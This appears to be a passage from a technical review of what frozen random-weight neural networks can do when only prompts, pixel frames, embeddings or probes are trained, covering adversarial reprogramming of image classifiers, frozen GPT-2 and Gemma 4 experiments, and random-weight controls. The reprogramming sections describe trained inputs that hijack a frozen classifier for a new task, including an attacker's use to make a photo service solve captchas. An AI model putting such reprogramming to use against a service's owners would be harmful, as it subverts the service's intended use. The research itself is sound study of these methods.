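The matrix $A$ and the vectors $b$ and $c$ come from the frozen random weights. The first two conditions make attention highest for the stored examples closest to $x$, and $h$ sets how quickly it falls with distance. The constant $\beta$ raises attention to the whole prompt, which pushes $\alpha$ toward 1. The last condition makes the value encode the answer. For points on a sphere, where each input has three coordinates, the conditions give five equations in 256 unknowns, which almost always have a solution when the weights are random.

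Hsu and Lai also tried finding the prompts by gradient descent. When only the attention weights were random, trained prompts worked, and their error fell slightly faster than that of the calculated prompts as the number of examples grew. When the embedding and output layer were random too, training failed, although calculated prompts still worked. They attribute the failure to the scale of the random weights, which made the attention scores too extreme for gradient descent. A failed attempt to tune a random network may therefore be due to its initialization rather than a limit on what prompts can do.

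The theorem is consistent with the two-example case because the inputs there have only one token. There is no content to reweight, and the prompt's effect can depend on the whole input through a single query. With longer inputs, a one-layer prompt can supply an answer based on the last token but not on the combination of tokens before it.

Other theorems use transformers whose weights were designed for the purpose. Wang, Chauhan and colleagues proved that a single such transformer, given the right prompt, can approximate any sufficiently smooth sequence-to-sequence function. They round inputs and outputs to a grid, which leaves a finite number of possible functions, and use the prompt as an index to select one. If the input and output are each one number, rounded to one of ten values, there are $10^{10}$ functions.

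Selecting one of those $10^{10}$ functions takes ten digits, as many as listing its ten outputs. The prompt therefore contains a complete description of the function, even though the weights, in a sense, already contain all of them.

Hu, Liu and colleagues, in *In-Context Algorithm Emulation in Fixed-Weight Transformers* (2026), build a smaller module that is closer to an interpreter. It has two attention layers with fixed weights and no feed-forward layers. It can imitate any algorithm in a class that includes steps of gradient descent and linear regression. Each algorithm in the class fits in a single attention layer. The prompt encodes the algorithm's parameters as token vectors. These vectors create large gaps between attention scores, so nearly all the attention goes to the positions needed for the next step of the calculation.

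According to *DeepThink* (2026), a paper on recurrent language models, the module handles a finite library of algorithms, and its weights depend on the class of functions, the desired accuracy and the permitted number of steps. The designer therefore has to choose these in advance. *A Theoretical Framework for Prompt Engineering* (2025) has a similar construction in which the prompt contains the weights of a whole neural network. The prompt needs at most as many tokens as the sum of the ranks of that network's weight matrices, so more complicated networks generally need longer prompts.

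Hu and colleagues suggest that large language models may switch algorithms in this way. Their proof shows that some weights make this possible, but pretraining might not produce such weights, and random initialization is even less likely to. The proof does rule out the general claim that prompts can only bring out a task the frozen weights were made for, because the module has a general method for following instructions and the prompt supplies the algorithm's parameters.

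### From embedding tables to prompts

Genewein and colleagues suggest that, if their findings extend to Zhong and Andreas's tasks, soft prompts should do only slightly worse on them than trained embeddings and unembeddings. This seems too optimistic for some of the tasks. Bracket matching is the most similar to coin tossing, because an average over the sequence gives the balance of opening and closing brackets. But even this task also requires the network to detect whether the running total ever dropped below zero.

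Retrieval is harder. In the two-step method described earlier, each value in the list first attends to the marker just before it. Trained position vectors can produce that pattern in the first layer, but a soft prompt can't, because it doesn't change the ratios of attention between content tokens, which the random weights set. The pattern could form in the second layer at the earliest, so a two-layer network would have no layer left for the second step. Decimal addition has a similar problem, since the network has to line up matching digits. This argument rules out only these methods, and training a prompt might find others.

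In modular addition, a much longer prompt might make up for frozen token embeddings, which training cannot arrange on a circle. The prompt could contain one vector for each of the 199 numbers, with a key that matches only that number and a value that encodes its position on the circle. In the first layer, each number's token would attend to its matching prompt vector, and the second layer could average the results. Such a prompt would have 199 × 1,024 = 203,776 trained parameters, as many as the token embedding table it replaces. Nobody appears to have tested this, and gradient descent might not find such a prompt.

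There is little direct evidence on random transformers beyond the coin experiments and Hsu and Lai's work on a single layer. Hsu and Lai cite Wang and Lin (2025), who observed that tuned prompts can make random transformers memorize finite datasets. By contrast, *Probing via Prompting* (2022) reports that prefixes on a random GPT-2 barely beat always guessing the most common label.

Zhong and Andreas's perfect scores with embedding tables therefore cannot replace a random-weight control on a short prompt. A six-vector prompt has far less influence over individual tokens, and a pretrained model that solves retrieval with one probably relies on attention patterns from its pretraining. That inference is unsafe for tasks that depend on simple counts or averages, because in the coin experiments, training 768 numbers was enough to make a random-weight network a good predictor.

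## Reprogramming image classifiers that were never trained

Several years earlier, experiments on image classifiers had raised the question of what a frozen random network can do. In *Adversarial Reprogramming of Neural Networks*, Elsayed, Goodfellow and Sohl-Dickstein (2018) trained a frame of pixels that makes a frozen classifier do a new task. Like a soft prompt, the frame is the same for every input. They called it an adversarial program because an attacker might use one, for example, to make an online photo service solve captchas.

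### A frame of pixels as a program

The experiments used six convolutional networks, which detect patterns by sliding small filters over an image. All six had been trained to sort photographs into the 1,000 categories of ImageNet, a large image collection. One of the new tasks was recognizing handwritten digits from the MNIST dataset.

The method places a digit, 28 pixels wide, at the center of a blank image 299 pixels wide. It then adds the program $P$, which fills the area around the digit:

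$$P = \tanh(W \odot M), \qquad X_{\text{adv}} = \tilde{X} + P$$

Here $\tilde{X}$ is the digit placed in an otherwise blank image, and $W$ holds the trained numbers. The mask $M$ is 0 where the digit is and 1 elsewhere, and tanh keeps every pixel value between −1 and 1. The frame has 265,851 trained numbers, slightly more than Li and Liang's prefix for GPT-2.

The network still outputs ImageNet categories, so before training, the researchers assigned the first ten categories to the digits 0 through 9 in order. "Tench" stands for 0, "goldfish" for 1, and "white shark" for 2. Training adjusts $W$ to raise the probability of the category assigned to each digit, with a penalty on large values of $W$.

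The method depends on the network being nonlinear. In a linear network, the frame would add the same amount to a category's score whatever the digit, so it could favor some answers but not change how the network processes the image. In a nonlinear network, the frame can change how a neuron responds to the digit. If the neuron outputs $\max(0, u + c)$, where $u$ comes from the digit and $c$ from the frame, a strongly negative $c$ keeps the output at zero, while a positive $c$ lets it vary with $u$ over a wider range.

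The fixed mapping makes the task harder because it discards most of the network's output. In *You Only Reprogram Once*, Li, Ansari and colleagues (2026) calculated a readout from all 1,000 output scores of an ImageNet-trained ResNet-18. This readout averaged 69.1% accuracy on 12 datasets without any trained pixels. Pixels trained for 200 passes through the data averaged 43.2% with a one-to-one mapping, even though the mapping was updated during training. The trained pixels did better on house numbers in street photographs, with 78.3% compared with 60.6% for the readout. A low score with a fixed mapping may therefore reflect the mapping as well as the frozen layers.

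### The first tests on random networks

Elsayed and colleagues repeated the digit experiment on the same six architectures with random weights. The table gives accuracy on new digits, where guessing would score about 10%.

| Network | Trained on ImageNet | Random weights |
|---|---|---|
| Inception V3 | 97.5% | 45.4% |
| Inception V4 | 96.5% | 18.6% |
| Inception-ResNet V2 | 97.4% | 11.4% |
| ResNet V2 152 | 95.3% | 10.3% |
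| ResNet V2 101 | 96.6% | 17.6% |
| ResNet V2 50 | 95.0% | 93.3% |

"Adversarial Reprogramming of Neural Networks" concluded that a network's original task "is important for adversarial reprogramming". But the benefit of training did not depend on digits resembling photographs, since the ImageNet-trained networks still scored about 97% when the pixels of every digit were scrambled.

"Adversarial Reprogramming of Neural Networks" describes the poor results on random networks as surprising, since theory suggested that such networks have a rich structure for a program to use. The paper suggests that the random weights might be badly scaled, but leaves open whether no good program existed or training failed to find one. The ResNet V2 results support a failure of training. The untrained ResNet V2 50 nearly matched its trained counterpart, while deeper untrained networks of the same family did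 little better than guessing. Scaling problems would produce this pattern because they compound from layer to layer.

*Adversarial Reprogramming of Text Classification Neural Networks* (Neekhara, Hussain and colleagues, 2018) also reports that reprogramming worked less well on untrained text classifiers. In *Why Adversarial Reprogramming Works, When It Fails* (Zheng, Feng and colleagues, 2021), an untrained AlexNet reached 20.5% on MNIST and an untrained EfficientNet 11.8%, compared with about 90% for both after ImageNet training. Training the program did not change the untrained EfficientNet's accuracy at all.

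Zheng and colleagues looked for an explanation in the gradients. For each digit image $i$, the gradient $g_i$ shows how changing the frame's pixels would change the error. A shared frame can help only if different images call for similar changes, which they measured as

$$r = \frac{\lVert \bar{g} \rVert_1}{\frac{1}{n}\sum_i \lVert g_i \rVert_1}$$

where $\bar{g}$ is the average gradient and $\lVert\cdot\rVert_1$ adds up absolute values. If half the images need a pixel brighter and the other half need it darker by the same amount, the gradients cancel and $r$ is 0. After training the program, $r$ was 19–21% in the most successful cases and 3–6% in the untrained networks.

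Low alignment may be a result of failure rather than its cause, since $r$ was not significantly correlated with the final accuracy before the program was trained. And because $r$ is a ratio, it cannot show whether all the gradients are tiny, as they might be in a badly scaled network.

*Cross-modal Adversarial Reprogramming* (Neekhara, Hussain and colleagues, 2021) reprogrammed image classifiers to classify text and DNA sequences. Each word or DNA letter had its own trained patch of pixels, much like a row in an embedding table. Randomly initialized convolutional networks did worse than pretrained ones on all six tasks. A random EfficientNet scored close to chance on four of them, including 24.9% accuracy at sorting news articles into four topics.

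A random vision transformer, which processes an image as a sequence of patches, was competitive with its pretrained version on reviews and topics, and had the highest accuracy of any reprogrammed network on movie reviews. It did much worse on DNA. Counting words is enough to classify 88.5% of the movie reviews correctly, so success on them requires little from the frozen layers. The transformer may also have had an advantage because its layer normalization works the same way before and after training, whereas many convolutional networks use normalization that depends on statistics recorded during training.

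### Silencing the unhelpful neurons

Englert and Lazić (2022), in *Adversarial Reprogramming Revisited*, proved that a suitable program can make a random network almost perfectly accurate on certain tasks. Their network has one hidden layer of $k$ neurons and takes images of $d$ pixels:

$$N(x) = \sum_{j=1}^{k} a_j \max(0,\ w_j \cdot x)$$

The entries of each $w_j$ are random with variance $1/d$, and each $a_j$ is $+1/\sqrt{k}$ or $-1/\sqrt{k}$ at random. The task is to distinguish noisy copies of a black-and-white pattern $\phi$ from noisy copies of its negative, $-\phi$. Each pixel flips with probability $1/2 - \tau$, so a small $\tau$ makes the task hard. The network's output should be positive for the first class and negative for the second.

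About half of the random neurons already push the output in the right direction. If $w_j$ points toward $\phi$ and $a_j$ is positive, the neuron responds mainly to the first class and raises the output, as it should. If $w_j$ points toward $-\phi$ and $a_j$ is negative, it responds mainly to the second class and lowers the output. The other half push the output in the wrong direction, and in an unmodified network the effects of the two groups largely cancel out.

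The program $p$, which is added to every image, silences the unhelpful half. If there are $u$ unhelpful neurons, it has to satisfy

$$w_j \cdot p = \begin{cases} 0 & \text{for helpful neurons} \\ -\sqrt{d/u} & \text{for unhelpful neurons} \end{cases}$$

For example, a network might have 10,000 input pixels and 400 neurons, about 200 of which are unhelpful. If every pixel is +1 or −1, an image typically shifts a neuron's input by about 1 in either direction. The program subtracts about 7 from the input of each unhelpful neuron, so those neurons almost never fire.

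These are $k$ equations in $d$ unknowns. With random weights they almost always have a solution if $k$ is no greater than $d$, which is why the theorem requires the network's width not to exceed its input dimension. Liu and colleagues' proof for transformers relies on the same kind of linear independence. This construction doesn't work in a wider network, though another program might.

The theorem also limits the noise and the length of the images. Roughly, $1/\tau$ must grow more slowly than $\sqrt{k}$, so that averaging over the neurons can overcome the noise. The images' length must grow more slowly than $d/\sqrt{k}$, because longer images would switch the silenced neurons back on. Under these conditions, the expected accuracy approaches 100% as the number of pixels grows.

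The program switches off unwanted units, as the trained biases do in the theorem by Williams and colleagues, but it has to shift all the units with one set of pixels instead of a separate bias for each. Which units are unwanted depends on $\phi$. If the two classes swap labels, the helpful units become unhelpful and vice versa, and a different program makes the same network give the opposite answers.

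### Normalization in untrained networks

The theorem covers only two-layer networks, so Englert and Lazić also ran experiments on six deep image classifiers. All of them use batch normalization, in which a layer subtracts a recorded mean $\mu$ from its input and divides by a recorded standard deviation $\sigma$:

$$z' = \frac{z - \mu}{\sigma}$$

The network normally records these statistics during training. An untrained network still has the software's default values, $\mu = 0$ and $\sigma = 1$, which leave the input unchanged, so it behaves as if it had no normalization.

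Most of the weights in these experiments came from a scheme that preserves a signal's size in linear layers, but ReLUs set negative values to zero, which halves the signal's average squared size at each layer. In a simple chain of 40 layers, the signal would shrink by a factor of about a million. The output would then hardly depend on the input, so a program would be hard to train. In ResNets, each block adds its output to its input, which prevents this shrinking but can make the signal grow too large.

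Englert and Lazić set the statistics by passing 50 images of random noise through each network and recording the means and variances. The noise contained no information about digits. They then froze the whole network, including its random weights and these statistics.

They combined digits and programs in two ways. One was a frame like that of Elsayed and colleagues. The other enlarged the digit to the size of the whole program and blended the two:

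$$X = vI + (1-v)P$$

where $I$ is the digit image. At $v \approx 0.046$, the digit is only faintly visible. The table shows average MNIST accuracy over five random draws of each network. The frame results are for digits that take up about a tenth of the image's width, close to the proportion in 2018.

| Random network | Frame, 2018 | Frame, 2022 | Blend, 2022 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inception V3 | 45.4% | 77.3% | 90.2% |
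| ResNet V2 50 | 93.3% | 77.1% | 88.8% |
| ResNet V2 101 | 17.6% | 78.3% | 90.9% |
| ResNet V2 152 | 10.3% | 33.6% | 72.0% |
| ResNet-50 | – | 67.2% | 91.1% |
| EfficientNet-B0 | – | 88.5% | 91.8% |

The earlier failures were therefore poor evidence that random networks lack usable structure. The weights were just as random in 2022, but a program could use them once the signals inside the network were reasonably sized. In transformers too, a random-weight control that fails because of bad scaling would make pretraining look more important than it is.

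EfficientNet is the clearest example. Its untrained versions scored at or near chance in most of the 2021 experiments, but EfficientNet-B0 had the highest accuracy of the six networks when tested with recorded statistics and a blended program. When the blend gave more weight to the digit ($v \approx 0.46$), it reached 95.1%, about as high as some of the ImageNet-trained networks in 2018.

Normalization probably does not account for the whole improvement. The 2018 and 2022 experiments also used different software and training settings, and ResNet V2 50 did worse in 2022 with a similar frame. Blending helped all six networks. A convolutional network's first layers combine only neighboring pixels, so most of a frame affects the digit only in later layers, while a blended program affects it from the first layer.

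Results also depended on chance. With the frame, ResNet V2 152 averaged 33.6% with a standard deviation of 25.9 percentage points. Englert and Lazić explain that where the spread was large, some runs produced a working program and others failed completely. So a single failed run is weak evidence about what a random network can do.

MNIST is also an easy test, since a linear classifier trained on the pixels gets about 92% of the digits right. At the same blend, the random networks scored 70–77% on pictures of clothing and 43–76% on handwritten Japanese characters. The results show that random image networks can support a useful program, but pretraining may still help on harder tasks.

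### When training makes reprogramming harder

Englert and Lazić also proved that training can make reprogramming fail. They considered a two-layer network trained on two classes of images. As vectors, images in the same class point in broadly similar directions, and images in different classes are at least 90 degrees apart. In the limit of infinite training, every neuron either becomes inactive or turns into a copy of one of two detectors, one for each class.

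The random network had many detectors, but this network has only two. A program can bias the network toward one answer, but it cannot reverse which detector responds more strongly to which pattern. If a new task's labels conflict with the two detectors, accuracy falls toward 50% as the number of pixels grows, unless the task is too noisy for the theorem to apply.

Zheng and colleagues' experiments are consistent with this explanation. An AlexNet trained on handwritten Chinese digits scored only 21.8% when reprogrammed to classify MNIST, about the same as one with random weights, although the two digit tasks seem much more alike than classifying digits and classifying photographs. The theorem does not cover networks like AlexNet, and Englert and Lazić left the question of whether long training has this effect in practice for later experiments. But distinguishing ImageNet's 1,000 categories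 probably requires many more kinds of detector than distinguishing ten digits, which may be why ImageNet training made AlexNet so much easier to reprogram.

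## Language models borrowed for other tasks, and how tuning changed the gap

Training on photographs made some image classifiers far easier to reprogram for handwritten digits. Lu, Abbeel and colleagues (2021), in *Pretrained Transformers As Universal Computation Engines*, tested whether training on text has a similar effect on tasks that contain no text. They froze most of GPT-2 and trained the rest to recall strings of bits, evaluate nested expressions, and classify images and proteins. They repeated the experiments on a GPT-2 with random weights.

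### A frozen GPT-2 with new inputs and outputs

In what Lu and colleagues call a frozen pretrained transformer, the attention and feed-forward weights keep the values that GPT-2 learned from text. Training adjusts four other parts:

- the input layer, which turns each piece of the new data into a vector of 768 numbers
- the position vectors
- the scales and shifts in layer normalization
- the output layer, which computes the answer from the vector at the last position.

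For a small image cut into 64 patches, these parts have about 106,000 parameters, or 0.086% of the network's total. Nearly half are in the position vectors and about a third are in layer normalization.

Unlike embedding-only training, this method changes parameters inside the network, namely those of the normalization steps. In each of the 12 layers, training can amplify or mute any of the 768 activations before they enter attention and again before they enter the feed-forward part. But information still moves between positions only through attention, whose weights are frozen.

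In the bit-memory task, the network receives five 1,000-bit strings, then one of them again with about half its bits hidden, and must output the complete string. In XOR, it compares two five-bit strings and outputs 1 wherever they differ. In ListOps, it evaluates expressions such as "[MIN 5 [MAX 2 3] 1]", which equals 1. The image tasks use MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, and CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten categories. A harder version of CIFAR-10 presents each photograph in grayscale, one pixel at a time, as 1,024 tokens. The last task is to assign a protein to one of 1,195 types of fold.

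The table gives test accuracy. It includes results for a network pretrained only on bit memory and for one with random weights whose means and variances match those of the text-pretrained model.

| Task | Random | Random, matched statistics | Pretrained on bit memory | Pretrained on text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bit memory | 75.8% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| XOR | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| ListOps | 34.3% | 37.4% | 35.4% | 38.4% |
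| MNIST | 91.7% | 97.2% | 97.8% | 98.0% |
| CIFAR-10 | 61.7% | 56.5% | 62.6% | 68.2% |
| CIFAR-10, pixel by pixel | 36.1% | 33.1% | 36.7% | 38.6% |
| Protein folds | 9.3% | 11.0% | 7.8% | 12.7% |

Some of the random network's scores are less impressive than they look. On bit memory, copying the visible half of the string and guessing the rest would score 75%, close to the network's score, so the network hardly ever used the matching string. On MNIST, it did no better than a linear classifier applied directly to the pixels.

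The pretrained and randomly initialized networks both solved XOR, but the pretrained one needed only about a fortieth as many training steps. It also learned bit memory and MNIST about four times as fast. On CIFAR-10 and proteins, it was more accurate but no faster.

Pretraining on bit memory worked almost as well for MNIST as pretraining on text, so the improvement on digits does not depend on anything specific to language. On proteins, however, the network pretrained on bits did worse than the randomly initialized one.

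Lu and colleagues also tested a frozen random LSTM, a comparison missing from Zhong and Andreas's study. They gave it 12 layers, position vectors and the transformer's residual connections. It did about as well as the random transformer on bit memory (75.0%) and MNIST (92.5%), but scored only 50.0% on XOR, which is chance, and 16.7% on ListOps. So the transformer's design mattered for some tasks, even with random weights.

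### Matching the means and variances

Pretrained weights differ from randomly initialized ones in both typical size and arrangement. To separate the two effects, Lu and colleagues drew random weights for each layer from a normal distribution with the same mean and standard deviation as that layer's pretrained weights. They did the same for the biases, layer normalization parameters and position vectors.

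Suppose the weights of a pretrained query matrix have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 0.1. A new random matrix can have the same mean and standard deviation, but its individual entries are unrelated to anything the model learned. If a network built from such matrices performs as well as the pretrained one, the size of the weights is enough to explain the benefit of pretraining. If it performs no better than an ordinary random network, the benefit must depend on something else, most likely how the weights are arranged.

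Matching these statistics closed the whole gap on bit memory, 5.5 of the 6.3 percentage points on MNIST, and half of the gap on proteins. On CIFAR-10, it reduced accuracy by about 5 points, perhaps because the pretrained sizes suit only the pretrained arrangement.

Lu and colleagues conclude that a simple change in initialization cannot reproduce the benefits of language pretraining. The CIFAR-10 results support this, but for bit memory and MNIST, the same control suggests that most of the gap arose because the random network was poorly scaled. Bad scaling had similarly made untrained image classifiers look impossible to reprogram.

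Wu, Li and Liang (2022), in *Insights into Pre-training via Simpler Synthetic Tasks*, measured how much of pretraining's benefit such statistics provide when training then adjusts every weight. They pretrained a small language model on artificial tasks, such as deleting repeated tokens from a sequence, and kept only the means and standard deviations of its weights. On six tasks, including summarization and reading comprehension, random weights with these statistics gave on average 39% of the benefit of ordinary text pretraining. Lowering only one number, the initial scale of the layer normalization before attention, gave 21%.

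A normal distribution with the right mean and variance can still leave out a few unusually large weights. Shuffling the weights within each layer avoids this problem because it changes only their positions. Shinnick, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Transformers Pretrained on Procedural Data Contain Modular Structures for Algorithmic Reasoning*, pretrained small transformers on simple artificial sequences and then trained all their weights on new tasks. Shuffling between the two stages greatly reduced the benefit of pretraining for retrieval and addition, but reduced it less for sorting and language modeling. *Procedural Pretraining* (2026) reports that shuffling eliminated the benefit on every task except sorting. In these experiments, most of the benefit of pretraining came from the arrangement of the weights.

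### After tuning the learning rate

The learning rate sets how far each training step moves the trained parameters. Lu and colleagues used a rate of 0.001 for every task except proteins, and apparently ran each experiment once. Rothermel, Li and colleagues (*Don't Sweep your Learning Rate under the Rug*, 2021) repeated four of the tasks with rates from 0.000001 to 0.01. For each kind of network, they chose the rate that did best on separate validation examples, then averaged the test results of three runs.

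The table gives their test accuracies. Each gap is the pretrained network's accuracy minus the random network's, in percentage points. Most weights were frozen in both networks.

| Task | Gap before tuning | Frozen random | Frozen pretrained | Gap after tuning | All trained, random start | All trained, pretrained start |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ListOps | 4.1 | 38.9% | 46.1% | 7.2 | 57.6% | 56.3% |
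| MNIST | 6.3 | 98.0% | 98.5% | 0.5 | 98.7% | 99.0% |
| CIFAR-10 | 6.5 | 61.8% | 66.3% | 4.5 | 77.8% | 77.7% |
| CIFAR-10, pixel by pixel | 2.5 | 44.2% | 54.7% | 10.5 | 62.0% | 67.8% |

Tuning almost eliminated the gap on MNIST but made it about four times as large on the pixel-by-pixel version of CIFAR-10. On every task except ordinary CIFAR-10, the tuned random network did at least as well as the pretrained network had in Lu and colleagues' experiments. Comparing a tuned network with an untuned one could therefore have favored either.

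These results agree with the statistics control. On MNIST, either better-scaled weights or a better learning rate closed most of the gap between the random and pretrained networks, so the gap mainly reflected how well training worked. On the pixel-by-pixel task, matching the statistics made the random network worse, and tuning helped the pretrained network more than the random one. Those results are better evidence that the arrangement of the pretrained weights is useful.

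Results with fewer layers support this too. Rothermel and colleagues tested a six-layer relative of GPT-2 on the pixel-by-pixel task. The pretrained network scored 51.1% with six layers and 54.7% with 12, while the random network scored 45.0% and 44.2%, so only the pretrained network benefited from the extra layers.

The ListOps comparison is harder to interpret because Rothermel and colleagues also repaired the data. The expressions were 500 to 2,000 tokens long, but the earlier software cut them off after 512 and dropped the closing brackets. Without those brackets, "[MIN 5 [MAX 2 3] 1]" becomes "[MIN 5 [MAX 2 3 1", where the final 1 could belong to the inner list, making the answer 3 instead of 1. No network could have solved the task reliably from such data, so the larger gap may come from the repairs, the tuning or both.

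Lu and colleagues' main claim was that a frozen pretrained transformer does about as well as one trained in full on the new task. With tuned learning rates, full training was better on all four tasks, by more than 11 points on ListOps and CIFAR-10. Their original learning rate was just below the point at which full training broke down. When they unfroze the whole pretrained network at that rate, its accuracy on CIFAR-10 fell to 32.9%. With a tuned rate, the same kind of network reached 77.7%.

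But the results still supported their claim that text pretraining helps a frozen network. The pretrained network beat the random one on all four tasks. The random network never reached the pretrained one's best accuracy, so the claim that pretraining speeds up learning also held for frozen networks.

The size of the gap may also depend on which parts the experimenter trains. Rothermel and colleagues always trained all four. Lu and colleagues had tried smaller combinations, and the table gives their MNIST results.

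| Parts trained | Random | Pretrained |
|---|---|---|
| Output layer only | 25% | 23% |
| Output and input layers | 28% | 85% |
| Output layer and layer normalization | 83% | 96% |
| All four parts | 92% | 98% |

Pretraining seems indispensable when only the input and output layers are trainable, but much less important when layer normalization is trainable too. One possible reason is that adjusting the normalization parameters can correct bad scaling inside a random network. Soft prompts and prefixes don't adjust these parameters, so the results of a random-weight control for one method may not apply to another.

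These smaller tests did not use tuned learning rates, and some of the figures conflict. On CIFAR-10, the paper gives both 24% and 55% for a random network with apparently the same parts trained. Zhong and Andreas's two-layer random transformers also solved some tasks with the layer normalization untrained.

### Gemma 4 and a robot arm

*Borrowed Geometry*, a study by the independent researcher Abay Bektursun, repeats the approach with a much larger model. Its most striking result is on a simulated robot task, moving cubes. A single frozen layer of Gemma 4 31B, with 488 million weights, processes the robot's state, and small trained networks use the result to choose actions. The robot succeeded 60.2% of the time on average with the pretrained layer, compared with 0.9% with a random layer.

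The average comes from three training runs. Two peaked at 96% and 88%, but the third collapsed to 0%, so the standard deviation is 45.9 points. A different pretrained layer gave a lower but steadier result of 42.4%, with a standard deviation of 5.4 points. This steadier result is better evidence that pretraining helped, though an existing method designed for such tasks reaches 74%.

The first random control had a fault. Transformers usually divide the product of a query and a key by $\sqrt{d_k}$ to keep attention scores at a reasonable size, but Gemma does not. According to Google DeepMind's *Gemma 4 Technical Report* (2026), the model normalizes its queries and keys instead. In a random network, the normalized entries have a size of about 1. With $d_k = 168$, the value that Bektursun gives for most layers, the scores then vary by about

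$$\sqrt{168} \approx 13$$

If one token's score is 13 higher than another's, it gets about 440,000 ($e^{13}$) times as much attention. Each random head therefore attends almost entirely to one arbitrary token. The pretrained layer's weights have adapted to this way of calculating attention.

Bektursun therefore tested a second random layer, which was built like GPT-2's and divided the scores as usual. It also had a success rate of 0%. This makes it less likely that the scaling fault explains the whole gap, but Bektursun ran the second control only once.

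The random layer did much better on another simulated robot task. Even with the scaling fault, a random Gemma layer averaged 86.9%, compared with 97.3% for the pretrained one. A frozen random layer evidently doesn't hurt performance much on some robot tasks, so the 59-point gap on the cube task is weak evidence about pretraining in general.

Bektursun also looked for the parts of Gemma that the new tasks use. One test measured how strongly each of 192 attention heads matches related words in English sentences. Another removed the heads one at a time and measured how much performance dropped on four tasks with strings of bits. Of the five heads whose removal hurt performance most, four were among the 38 that matched related words most strongly. An overlap this large would happen by chance about 0.6% of the time.

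In the cube task, removing one of these four heads cut the success rate from 63% to 10%, while removing a weak word-matching head from the same layer cut it to 47%. The difference was smaller on average across five training runs. But within that layer, heads that matched words more strongly tended to matter less. It is therefore plausible, but not well established, that the robot controller uses word-matching mechanisms.

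The frozen layers were an advantage on some tasks but not others. On a test of recalling paired items, six frozen Gemma layers got about 5% of the bits wrong, while a small transformer trained from scratch got 44% wrong, close to chance. But a similar small transformer made fewer errors than frozen Gemma on brackets (0.1% compared with 2.7%) and also did better at copying.

Google DeepMind lists images among Gemma's pretraining data, so Bektursun is mistaken in describing the weights as pretrained only on text. The comparison between pretrained and random layers still stands because the robot's input was numerical readings, not images, but the benefit of pretraining may not have come from text alone.

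### When no network is a better control

A pretrained network can also beat a random one because the random layers hurt performance. Comparing both with a version that omits the borrowed network helps reveal this. Researchers have made this comparison in time-series forecasting, which predicts quantities such as electricity use or traffic from their past values.

*Are Language Models Actually Useful for Time Series Forecasting?* (Tan, Merrill and colleagues, 2024) examined three forecasting methods that use language models. One, OneFitsAll, freezes and trains the same parts of GPT-2 as Lu and colleagues did. Tan and colleagues either removed GPT-2 or replaced it with one small trained layer. In 19 of 26 comparisons, at least one of these simpler versions had a lower error than the original method. They also found that replacing a language model's pretrained weights with random ones did not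 make forecasts worse.

Later studies are more favorable to pretraining. *Random Initialization Can't Catch Up* (2025) reports that models starting from language-model weights forecast better than those starting from random weights, and estimates that no amount of extra data would close the gap. In one design tested in *Rethinking the Role of LLMs in Time Series Forecasting* (2026), pretrained weights beat random ones on all 17 test datasets.

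However, in that design, removing the language model also gave better forecasts than using random weights on all 17 datasets. On five of them, removing it was better than using even the pretrained weights, so the pretrained model's lead over the random one there shows only that it harmed the forecasts less. A random-weight control can therefore exaggerate the value of pretraining even when both networks are properly tuned.

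### Easier to teach

GPT-2 outperformed a random network at classifying photographs presented as sequences of gray pixels because pretraining on text had made its frozen layers more useful for the task. Pretraining had not taught it the task itself, so the new training had to supply the vectors for the pixels and the link from the final vector to each category.

Pretraining may help a network combine information from different tokens in fewer layers. Lu and colleagues tested this on their version of ListOps, using only the first few layers and training just the output layer and layer normalization. With two layers, the pretrained network scored 36% and the random one 16%. With six, the scores were 38% and 35%. The random network seems to need more layers to mix information to a similar degree, though the faults in the data make it unclear what either network had learned about the expressions.

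Shinnick and colleagues provide a clearer example of a mechanism that is useful across tasks. They pretrained a small transformer to repeat its input, then transferred only the attention layers to a new network and trained all of that network on retrieval. Accuracy reached 99.0%, compared with 18.8% when they transferred the whole pretrained network. Repeating a sequence and looking up an item in a list are different tasks, but both require attention to find earlier tokens. The other pretrained layers apparently made the new task harder to learn.

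*LLM Pretraining Shapes a Generalizable Manifold* (2026) finds that a pretrained language model learns time-series forecasting faster than the same network with random weights. It similarly proposes that training mainly aligns the new data with a few directions already present in the model. This is close to Zhong and Andreas's idea of subspace selection, except that pretraining would have made the available directions more useful.

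Pretraining can make a network better at learning a task without teaching it the task itself. In *Can You Learn to See Without Images?* (2025), researchers trained vision transformers on sequences of abstract symbols, such as nested brackets, before training them on images. These networks learned to classify images better than networks that skipped the first stage, and shuffling the weights between the stages removed nearly all of the benefit. The first stage contained no images, so it could not have taught the networks to recognize them, but it gave the networks a better starting point for learning to do so. Similarly, when a trained interface works better on a pretrained model than on a random one, the pretrained model may have been easier to teach without already having the ability.

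## Probes and interpretability tools run on untrained models

Researchers also look for what a model has learned in its hidden vectors, usually with a probe, a small classifier that learns to predict some property from a frozen model's activations. For example, a researcher might run sentences through a language model and train a probe to label each word as a noun, verb and so on from its hidden vector. If the probe does well on new sentences, the model seems to encode parts of speech. But probes often do well on random networks too, because training the probe can supply the ability, just as training a prefix can.

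### How a random network keeps words apart

A random network scrambles its input but usually preserves the information in it. If two words enter as different vectors, random matrices almost always map them to different vectors, so a probe can still learn which is a noun and which is a verb.

A rough calculation shows how much a simple probe can memorize. Suppose each word $w$ has a random vector $e_w$ of length 1 in $d$ dimensions. A linear probe can score a tag $t$ by comparing $e_w$ with the sum of the vectors of all $n_t$ words that have this tag:

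$$e_w \cdot \sum_{v \in t} e_v \;\approx\; \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } w \text{ has tag } t \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases} \quad \text{with an error of about } \sqrt{n_t/d}$$

With 1,000 dimensions and 100 words per tag, the error is about 0.3, so the right tag usually gets the highest score. The vectors contain nothing about grammar, and the probe learns all the tags from its training data.

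Random image encoders also preserve much of their input. In *Decoding Projections From Frozen Random Weights in Autoencoders*, Thomas, Ramani and colleagues trained a decoder to rebuild images from the output of a frozen random encoder. The decoder recovered the broad structure of the images, and the researchers recommend random weights as a baseline.

### Untrained sentence encoders

Zhang and Bowman (2018), in *Language Modeling Teaches You More Syntax than Translation Does*, measured how well probes do on untrained LSTMs. Their probe, which had one hidden layer of 1,000 units, predicted either a word's part of speech (45 tags) or its supertag (1,327 tags), a more detailed label for how the word combines with its neighbors. They also varied the amount of labeled training text.

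The table compares an untrained LSTM with one trained as a language model on 63 million sentences. The baseline gives each word its most common tag, regardless of context.

| Task and share of labeled text | Baseline | Untrained LSTM | Trained LSTM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Part of speech, 100% | 89.9% | 93.7% | 96.9% |
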